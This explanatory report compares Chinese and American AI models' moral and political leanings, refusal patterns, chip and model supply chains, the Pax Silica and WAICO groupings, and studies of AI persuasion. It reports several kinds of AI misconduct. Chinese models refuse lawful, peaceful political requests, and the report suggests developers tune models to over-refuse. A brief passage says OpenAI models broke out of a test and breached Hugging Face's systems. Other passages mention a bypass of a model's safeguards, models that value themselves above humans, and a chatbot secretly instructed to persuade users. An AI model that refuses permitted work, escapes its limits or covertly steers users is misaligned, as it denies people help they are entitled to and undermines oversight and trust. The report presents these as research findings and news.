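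Every model in the study resembled the American participants more than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, models' similarity to Chinese participants was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. The developer's country changed this gap by only 0.03, which implies a gap of about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference. Five models, three of them American, refused to answer at least one World Values Survey item every time they were asked, so the main result for that survey comes from the other 15.

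Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese made little difference. On the World Values Survey items, matching the language to the participants raised similarity by about 0.04, as did matching the stated nationality. With these instructions included, the developer's country also had a tiny but detectable effect (0.004) on the moral foundations answers.

Haslett and colleagues then removed parts of each questionnaire to see which ones produced the American tilt. Models and Americans rated the six statements about care much higher than Chinese participants did, and removing those statements narrowed the gap the most, by roughly a third. On the World Values Survey, no single item accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese participants were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of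 claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones.

People within each country also disagree. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. The models may therefore resemble Americans partly because Americans' answers are easier for any typical pattern to match. That can't be the whole explanation, since each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans considerably more than the Chinese average did. But a national average can be a poor guide to the outlook of a nation, and people who talk about value blocs tend to treat the two as the same.

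The surveys and the descriptions of political figures cover mostly different topics. Haslett and colleagues left out World Values Survey questions about security and political regimes because Chinese participants' answers to some of them were missing. Their result therefore concerns sex, family, honesty and violence, and the models could still differ sharply over Taiwan or the Communist Party.

Both patterns appeared in one exploratory experiment, *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which compared how DeepSeek and four American models rated the acceptability of conduct in a series of scenarios. All the models' answers in Mandarin leaned towards a Western moral baseline. DeepSeek's answers differed most from the American models' on Mandarin scenarios about institutions, such as official corruption.

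Some evidence points towards less agreement on morals. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 86,400 test items in six languages. Each item is a dilemma between an action that fits a list of 12 Chinese social values and one that conflicts with it. Models differed in how often they chose the action that fits the list, and the answers to the same dilemma could differ between languages. Some of this variation may be political, because the list covers values for the nation as well as for personal life.

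### Whether models favour their own countries

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) compared how DeepSeek, Grok, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the French model Mistral rated six leaders on the economy, foreign affairs, human rights and the environment. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the others did, especially in simplified Chinese. But it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and placed Xi slightly below neutral on human rights.

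The other models showed little favouritism toward their own countries' leaders. Mistral rated Macron no more favourably than its rivals did, and both American models rated Joe Biden positively and Donald Trump negatively. The ratings also did not simply match the views of the models' owners. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelensky very favourably, contrary to the views Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was expressing at the time.

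*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) examined which stage of training leads models to favour some countries over others. The researchers compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of seven small open-weight models by having them judge disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the model must choose which side acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles and asked which side acted less justifiably, to cancel out effects of wording.

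Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The other three Chinese models ended near neutral or mildly against China. By chance alone, six of seven models would all move towards their makers' side, or all move away from it, about one time in eight. The test is therefore good evidence that Qwen's post-training made it favour China, but only weak evidence that post-training generally moves models towards their makers' side.

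This appears to conflict with the experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which extra pretraining on state-scripted news made a model's answers more favourable to China's government. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a pretrained model may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal, and post-training could then make them visible. The experiments also measured different things. A model might describe China's institutions in Beijing's terms without favouring China in a dispute over airspace.

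The verdict on a model can depend heavily on the test, as it does with Qwen 2.5. Buyl and colleagues used a larger version and found it friendly to the United States and Europe compared with other Chinese models. Bladon and Bent used a small version, whose answers favored China over the United States more strongly than over Venezuela or Indonesia. The results don't strictly conflict, because the second study compares Qwen with neutrality rather than with other models, but either result alone would give readers the wrong idea of Qwen.

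### What Chinese models refuse or leave out

Chinese and American models differ most clearly in what they decline to discuss. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while none of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

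Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false or left out important facts. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another explained how China manages the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites. A user who doesn't already know the facts could easily miss such omissions.

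On the thirty questions about less sensitive matters, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, so Chinese models don't seem to be generally evasive or worse at answering. Each model refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country made a much larger difference than the language. Language can matter more for tone. In the audits by Waight and colleagues, one American model could sound more favourable to Beijing just because the question was in Chinese.

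Pan and Xu cannot prove that regulation causes the refusals. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was the only one whose tested version came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023. That fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins might also account for its lower refusal rate.

Pan and Xu's models date from 2023 and 2025. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and made versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. These are the shares of requests that the models refused:

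| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the difference between the columns. In one case, Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China, instead pointing the user to official channels.

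The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the requests favoured the government. They refused 24 percent of requests to express support for the government and 54 percent of requests to organise others in its support. This resembles what political scientists have found about China's internet censors, who suppress calls to collective action more consistently than they suppress complaints. But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that merely criticised the government. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because failing to block something forbidden has worse consequences for them than blocking something harmless.

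American models share some of this pattern, as the bottom row of the table shows. The Oversight Board found similar caution about leaders in countries with restrictive speech laws. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports signs of censorship in every model tested. The paper's classifier could tell sanitised Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the two groups of models when they tested more broadly whether Chinese developers' models are especially prone to refuse political requests compared with other harmful ones. The estimate suggested that they are, but randomly relabelling the models' countries produced a gap at least as large about a quarter of the time. The two groups do differ sharply when the subject is China itself.

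### Why morals might match while politics differ

Narrow censorship explains much of the political difference between the models. A developer in Beijing has strong reasons to control its model's answers about protests, dissidents and the Communist Party, but few reasons to change its advice about divorce. The Chinese safety test covers "core socialist values", but it checks for listed forbidden content and doesn't require a distinctively Chinese view of family life. The similarity in the models' moral views needs a separate explanation.

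Chinese models may differ from the Chinese participants in the World Values Survey partly because they learn from so much English text. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the web is in English, and a developer that wants as much text as possible will use a lot of it. If a model learns its moral judgements mainly from English and carries them into other languages, asking in Chinese would change little, which is what the study found. A model that learned only from the Chinese web might still differ from the survey participants, because people who write online are a poor sample of the population and many of the participants rarely post anything.

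Developers in both countries also use similar methods. A common aim of post-training is to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the moral foundations survey measures as care. That fits the unusually high care ratings from Chinese and American models. It explains less about the models' answers on casual sex or benefit fraud, unless the people who judge those answers share a view of what counts as harm.

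Such views vary by culture, though perhaps less than the idea of value blocs would suggest. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight sets of human judgements about whether text, images or chatbot replies were offensive or unsafe. They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones, using a map based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight sets, a rater's zone helped predict the ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by less than 5 percent on average.

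Saakyan and colleagues also divided the map into quarters, according to whether a country's people lean towards traditional or secular values, and towards survival (economic and physical security) or self-expression. In most of the sets they could check, roughly 10 percent of items were probably unsafe according to only one of the four quarters. With a stricter threshold, the figure fell to about 3 percent. For example, one comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quarter found it offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quarter did.

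Raters may also have disagreed about some of the other 90 percent, because an item that divided the quarters two against two would not count. Still, the figures suggest that if each country used only its own raters in post-training, their models would probably come to disagree about religion and sexuality before much else. At present, developers who follow the same published methods may be producing similar models partly because few safety datasets record where the raters come from.

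Distillation is another possible explanation, since OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This could explain how American judgements spread to some Chinese models, but not where the American models got them. To explain the whole result, distillation would also need to have shaped most of the Chinese models in the study.

As models become more capable, their values might also converge, whoever builds them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property." They used thousands of these choices to estimate each model's ranking of the outcomes. Larger models' rankings were more consistent. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than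 1 percent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. The rankings of more capable models were also more alike.

This convergence counts against the prediction that national models will drift apart as they improve, though overlapping training data could also explain it. Shared preferences are also not necessarily good. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued themselves above humans. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, even in situations the training hadn't covered. A developer could presumably use the same method to give its model a different outlook by choosing a different assembly.

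Bladon and Bent's method could help separate these explanations. If Chinese models already answer moral surveys like Americans before post-training, their training text is probably responsible. If they start doing so only after it, shared methods or distillation become more likely. The answer would also help predict how long the similarity will last, because a government can change post-training more easily than it can replace the training text.

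### Old models and unobserved conduct

Most of these results describe models that few people still use. Buyl and colleagues tested versions from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models in Haslett and colleagues' study, such as Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, date from mid-2025. The main exception is the experiment on petitions, which shows that the political differences persisted into 2026. No equally recent study here covers private morals, so the claim that current Chinese models lean toward American views on them is an extrapolation.

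Small changes in wording can also alter a model's survey answers. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked a 2022 Google model how important religion was in its life, then repeated the question with "unimportant" and with both words in each order. The answers shifted with the wording. Newer models may be steadier. Haslett and colleagues averaged 20 answers to each item, but averaging answers to one wording doesn't remove an error that the wording causes.

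The main limitation of a survey is that it measures only expressed values. Two models that give the same answer about benefit fraud might behave differently when a user asks for help with a dishonest claim. Refusals are closer to conduct, since withholding help affects the user, and Liu and colleagues found a gap between what models said about requests and how they handled them. They asked the four Chinese models, in Chinese, to judge whether each request involved organising other people. Three of the four always gave a judgement, and they correctly judged that 95 percent of the requests that only voiced political criticism involved no organising. Yet the Chinese models often refused when users asked for help with such criticism.

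## How far AI supply chains and alliances are separating

Chinese and American models can divide populations over politics only if each population mostly uses its own side's models. Chips alone can't have this effect, since a Chinese model gives the same answers on an American chip as on a Chinese one. A split in supply chains therefore matters here only insofar as it determines which models people use.

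Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, expects AI hardware to split into two separate systems while software keeps crossing between them. In a September 2026 commentary for Caixin Global, she argues that a government can count chips and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. She thinks this partial split would leave everyone paying for duplicate infrastructure and neither side more secure.

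*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, scores how strongly each side supplies each layer of AI technology on a scale from 0 to 4, based on market shares. "Other G7+" means the rest of the G7 and the EU, plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
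| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Chips | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud data centres | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Network equipment | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The American score for chips is low because it covers manufacturing and leaves out design, where companies such as Nvidia lead.

### Chips and data centres

The most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in countries friendly to the United States. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and two South Korean companies supply about 85 percent of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. In October 2022, the US government restricted China's access to these chips and to the machines for making them, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions. China is probably 5 to 10 years from producing its own chip-design software or the lithography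 machines that print the finest circuits, according to analysts' estimates that Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) cite in a note for the European research network SUERF.

Some trade continues. Since January 2026, American officials have reviewed sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they should be refused, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Foreign companies still supply about three quarters of China's chipmaking equipment, Goujon and colleagues report. The United States and its partners also depend on China, the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. In 2023, China answered American chip controls by restricting exports of germanium, which is used in the fibre-optic cables that data centres need in large quantities. Natalucci and Rebucci think this dependence limits how far the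 United States can push China out of the chip industry.

American companies spent about ten times as much as Chinese ones on data-centre infrastructure in 2025. Huawei tried to sell small numbers of its AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but had little success under the threat of American retaliation.

Developers in China can use American chips that can't be shipped there by renting them in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and connecting over the internet. Chinese developers have relied on foreign servers in this way, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them. The rule requires a seller to get a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries, according to the law firm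 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across connected sites. Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

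The US government's need for such a rule suggests that hardware has been harder to restrict than García-Herrero's argument implies. But customers who rent hundreds of chips sign contracts and pay bills, which makes them much easier to find than someone who has downloaded a file. It is too early to know whether the rule will work.

### Models

The leading American models are mostly closed, so users reach them through the developer's servers, while the leading Chinese ones are mostly open-weight. A developer or its government can cut off a closed model overnight. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its Claude Fable 5 model for all users, days after launch, when someone found a way around its safeguards and the US government applied export controls. Goujon and colleagues write that the episode made open-weight models more attractive abroad, because nobody can revoke access to a model a user has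 already downloaded.

Models from Chinese developers made up 41 percent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and models from American developers made up 31 percent. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 1.4 billion downloads. The shares are based on the developer's home country, so they don't show where users are. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model many times while another serves millions of people from a single copy.

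Some of those users are American. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by giving its engineers Chinese models by default. When OpenAI models broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to use closed models to respond. Their safeguards blocked its requests, so it ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to contain the attack. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that each bloc uses only its own models, though a model's answers about Taiwan hardly matter for such uses.

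Capabilities also seem to flow from American models to Chinese ones. The State Department accuses Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on a large scale, and in April 2026 it ordered its diplomats to raise concerns about this with other governments, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. It also told them to warn of the risks of using the distilled models, according to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. China rejects the accusations and says the United States wants a monopoly.

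García-Herrero argues that controls on distillation can't work because it leaves almost no trace. That may be too strong, since an American company can notice when a group of accounts sends it millions of similar questions. Goujon and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks on customers for this reason. But once a Chinese company has trained a model on the answers and released it, enforcing a ban would mean policing everyone who runs the model.

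The November US rule on remote access also abolished the export-control category for model weights (a model's trained parameters). The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration had never enforced it.

China could do more than the United States to stop the flow of open-weight models, by releasing fewer of them. Giving models away earns little money, and some Chinese developers have already adopted licences that require large commercial users to negotiate terms. Goujon and colleagues think the Chinese government may become less keen on open release as models become more dangerous. ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reports that the government has considered restricting foreign access. Existing copies would keep working, but within a year or so they would be well behind the best models. García-Herrero's argument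 therefore holds for models that are already out but is weaker for future ones.

### Applications and standards

The clearest separation between populations is in the applications they use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, where providers must satisfy the government's rules on content. American platforms dominate most other markets, and Chinese applications have most of their users in China and some emerging economies. This separates China from other countries but doesn't divide the rest of the world in two, since people in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia can use both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

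Companies outside China aren't tied to one side. Goujon and colleagues point out that changing models is far easier than replacing hardware, and that many companies run several models at once. They expect China to try to use the popularity of its models to build reliance on Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centres. Companies would then depend on China much more deeply, but this would require chips that China can't yet make in sufficient numbers.

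Mobile networks are already partly separate. Chinese suppliers have a near-monopoly in China, while the United States and several of its partners exclude them from their "trusted networks". In the rest of the world, the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales since 2018.

Technical standards don't follow the alliances closely. Countries differ on how to use the upper 6 GHz radio band, which will be important for next-generation mobile networks. China has assigned it to mobile broadband, and in 2025 Brazil, India and several EU countries signalled that they would do the same. The United States, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia reserve the whole 6 GHz band for Wi-Fi. India and the EU have since joined the American-led AI grouping, but they are closer to China on this question.

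### Pax Silica and WAICO

That grouping, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, its founding declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* lists Qatar, Finland, India, the Philippines and Costa Rica among the newer members.

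The declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full, is about supply. The signatories want to reduce "coercive dependencies", coordinate the protection of sensitive technology, and build only networks and data centres free from control by "entities of concern". The text does not mention China. It commits members to very little, using verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "seek". Spain's Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that adds no new policy on chips. The declaration does not forbid members from joining other organisations.

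The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Ten are in Africa and twelve in Asia, and the others include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance on AI under the principles of the UN Charter, and mentions no specific duties for members (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

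A country could in principle belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, since the first concerns supply chains and the second concerns governance. But their sponsors disagree about governance. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation urged countries to reject global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

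By August, the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to choose a side. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. It was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send it. In October, the department took much the same position in public, telling the Associated Press that Pax Silica has no room for a country that also takes a substantial part in projects serving "a competing vision for super intelligence", as reported in Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

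The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and that AI "should not be owned by major countries". The reply suits China's position. As Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press, the United States already has a strong network of allies, while China still has to win over other countries.

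### Countries that deal with both sides

Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within about three weeks. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, joined Pax Silica on the country's behalf in Washington in June 2026, then signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai in July. Kazakhstan can attract both sides because it has minerals that AI hardware needs and cheap electricity for data centres. Its government signed a deal in 2026, with Nvidia taking part, that could bring in up to $10 billion for a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials.

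In late October, four months after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the Associated Press still described it as part of both groups and as benefiting from both. This suggests that countries did not have to choose, since Kazakhstan should have been the first to be penalised for refusing. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, said that "everyone is hedging", but she also called Kazakhstan's position "very precarious". The November rule gives American officials another means of pressure. It restored licence requirements for groups of countries that have long included Kazakhstan, so the officials could probably hold up the Nvidia chips.

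Kazakhstan may also be unusual. It borders Russia and China, both founding members of WAICO, so staying out would have had drawbacks. Few countries have as much to offer both sides, and Reuters knew of no other country that had joined both groups by August. Most countries can hedge more quietly by joining one group, or neither, and buying from both sides.

Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, and in May 2026 the Trump administration assured it that membership did not mean choosing between the United States and China. By August, according to García-Herrero, Singapore had been told in a letter to choose. She argues that it can't comply, because a ban on Chinese models would badly damage its economy and wouldn't keep them out.

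Other countries could try to form a third group. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) describe an "N-2 problem", in which every country except the United States and China depends on at least one of them for AI. They propose "coordinated specialization", in which countries can gain influence by specialising in different parts of AI instead of each trying to build everything.

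Rhodium scores the other G7+ countries 2.5 on chips, far above either the United States or China. Neither power can make the most advanced chips without lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could therefore demand a great deal in return for continued supply. But the same countries score only 0.2 on models and 0.0 on cloud data centres. This suggests that, unless those scores rose, their people would still mostly use American or Chinese models, perhaps with local adjustments.

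Politics makes a third group even harder to form. García-Herrero notes that the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, the same month it proposed measures to make Europe more independent in technology. She thinks Europe is giving its advantage in lithography to the United States for almost nothing.

### What holds each group together

There is some evidence that shared values hold Pax Silica together. June's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ends by invoking "shared values of entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law". Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has said that it stands for "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and will resist foreign censorship and burdensome regulation, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. These are real commitments about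 how to run an economy, but they have little to do with the family, religion or sexual morality, and Pax Silica's founding declaration doesn't mention democracy or human rights.

Shared morals are also an unlikely explanation for the membership of each group. Pax Silica includes Finland, India, Qatar and Israel, although the last two have long had no formal diplomatic relations. WITA, a Washington trade association, describes the group as "a coalition of nodes", whose early members each had something the AI supply chain needs, such as memory chips, energy or money. WAICO includes communist Cuba and Laos, but also Brazil and Indonesia, which are large democracies with very different religious traditions. Several of its members are hostile to the United States, so political alignment probably explains part of its membership.

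The United States doesn't treat the groups as blocs in its chip policy either. The November rule extended licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries because American officials feared that buyers there would pass the chips on to China. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, while Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO. The other two are Thailand and Malaysia, which had promised in a 2025 trade deal to align with American export controls. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in these countries without a licence, but the exporter has to report the shipment.

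Both groups are closer to trading clubs with a security purpose than to full value blocs, because the people and AI systems in each do not share a distinctive set of values. A country's reasons for belonging can change with the market. The United States can now press other countries to keep Chinese chips out because China has few to sell. Goujon and colleagues expect this pressure to weaken if China learns to mass-produce chips. García-Herrero thinks a Chinese breakthrough in lithography would deepen the split in hardware, but would also give countries such as Kazakhstan a second supplier and a better reason to refuse to choose a side.

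## Whether AI use pushes the values of populations apart

National values were moving apart long before AI chatbots were widely used. Interviewers for the World Values Survey asked the same 40 questions about values in all seven rounds from 1981 to 2022, and 76 countries took part at least twice. The answers of 406,185 people show that the gaps between national averages widened on 27 of the questions and shrank or stayed about the same on the other 13. AI can't have caused this, since the data end in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

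Countries diverged most over personal freedom. The spread of national averages grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia, and 42 percent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. But a question's connection with religion and tradition was a poor predictor of whether countries diverged on it.

Some countries' values moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. Often, though, only one group's values changed much. People in Europe, the Americas and Oceania grew more accepting of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, while average answers in Asia and Africa hardly changed.

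Countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values, and richer countries' values are further from the world's midpoint. But growing richer hasn't had the same effect everywhere. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

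The link between how close countries are geographically and how similar their values are roughly doubled in strength between the first round and the seventh, although the first-round figure is based on only 11 countries. Countries with similar religions also have more similar values than their incomes would suggest. Neighbouring countries converged while distant ones diverged, which is roughly what we would expect if value blocs were forming.

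Most of the divergence comes from rich Western countries moving away from everyone else, rather than from several groups moving away from each other, so the world is still some way from splitting into rival blocs. The divergence has also slowed. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, nearly all of it happened before about 2009, so there is no sign that smartphones and social media sped it up.

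### Civilizations and their critics

Huntington set out his thesis about conflict between civilizations in a 1993 article and a 1996 book. He divided the world into seven or eight civilizations, including the Western, Islamic, Hindu, Orthodox and Chinese.

Saakyan and colleagues grouped their raters using a map of cultural zones that gives Huntington some support. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built the map from the World Values Survey, and countries with a common religious history tend to sit near one another on it. The countries' positions come from the survey data, but Inglehart and Welzel drew the borders between the groups themselves, and they split Huntington's West into Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe and the English-speaking countries.

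In *Identity and Violence* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen objected to sorting people by civilization because everyone has many identities. A woman in Kuala Lumpur may be a Muslim, a surgeon, a feminist and a Malaysian, and which of these matters most depends on what she is deciding. Huntington classed India as Hindu, although it has more Muslims than almost any other country. Sen also thought such labels could do harm, because people who keep hearing that one identity outranks the others may start to act on that belief. A government that builds a chatbot to speak for a national civilization risks the same harm.

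Statistical tests have generally not supported Huntington's prediction that conflict is more likely between countries from different civilizations. Bruce Russett, John Oneal and Michaelene Cox (2000) compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992. After accounting for factors such as distance, alliances, trade and democracy, they found that pairs from different civilizations were no more likely to clash than pairs from the same one. Errol Henderson and Richard Tucker (2001) used data going back to 1816 and found that, before the Cold War, countries were more likely to fight others in their own civilization than those outside it. Huntington replied to Russett and his colleagues that his thesis concerned the world after the Cold War, which their data barely covered. Giacomo Chiozza (2002) extended the comparison to 1997 and still found no greater risk across civilizational borders. These tests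 cover only wars and armed disputes, so cultural distance might still make it harder to agree on a treaty.

Psychologists usually find more disagreement about values within countries than between them. In the World Values Survey, countries whose people agree more with one another, such as Sweden, Norway, China and Ghana, tend to have averages further from the rest of the world's than countries with more internal disagreement, such as India and South Africa. A bloc with distinctive values would therefore probably need more agreement among its own people. The survey shows no general trend towards such agreement, as disagreement has grown in some countries and shrunk in others.

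### Whether conversations change opinions

AI can add to these differences only if using it changes what people think. In the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

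One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, and xAI's Grok 3 moved them by about 9. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly with information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Models told to recast an issue in terms of the person's own moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. People may therefore have changed their beliefs about the facts behind a policy more than their values. The claims were not always true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

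Conversations can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

All these participants had agreed to discuss politics with a model whose task was to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

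The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). In another group, a single open argument about basic income at the end of the study moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would shift the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point or so, and the open argument by about 21.

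The hidden campaign had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. Even among participants who received an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased than other participants did and was less willing to keep using it.

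People may not talk to chatbots about politics often. In one week in September 2026, about 6 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

A government could go much further than this experiment by requiring changes to a model's post-training, shaping its answers on every subject, and doing so for decades. Velez and colleagues point out that users may abandon a chatbot that seems biased, but they can't easily do so if every permitted chatbot has the same bias. However, the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects where opinions are more settled. Many people probably have settled opinions on religion and family life.

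### What writing suggestions change

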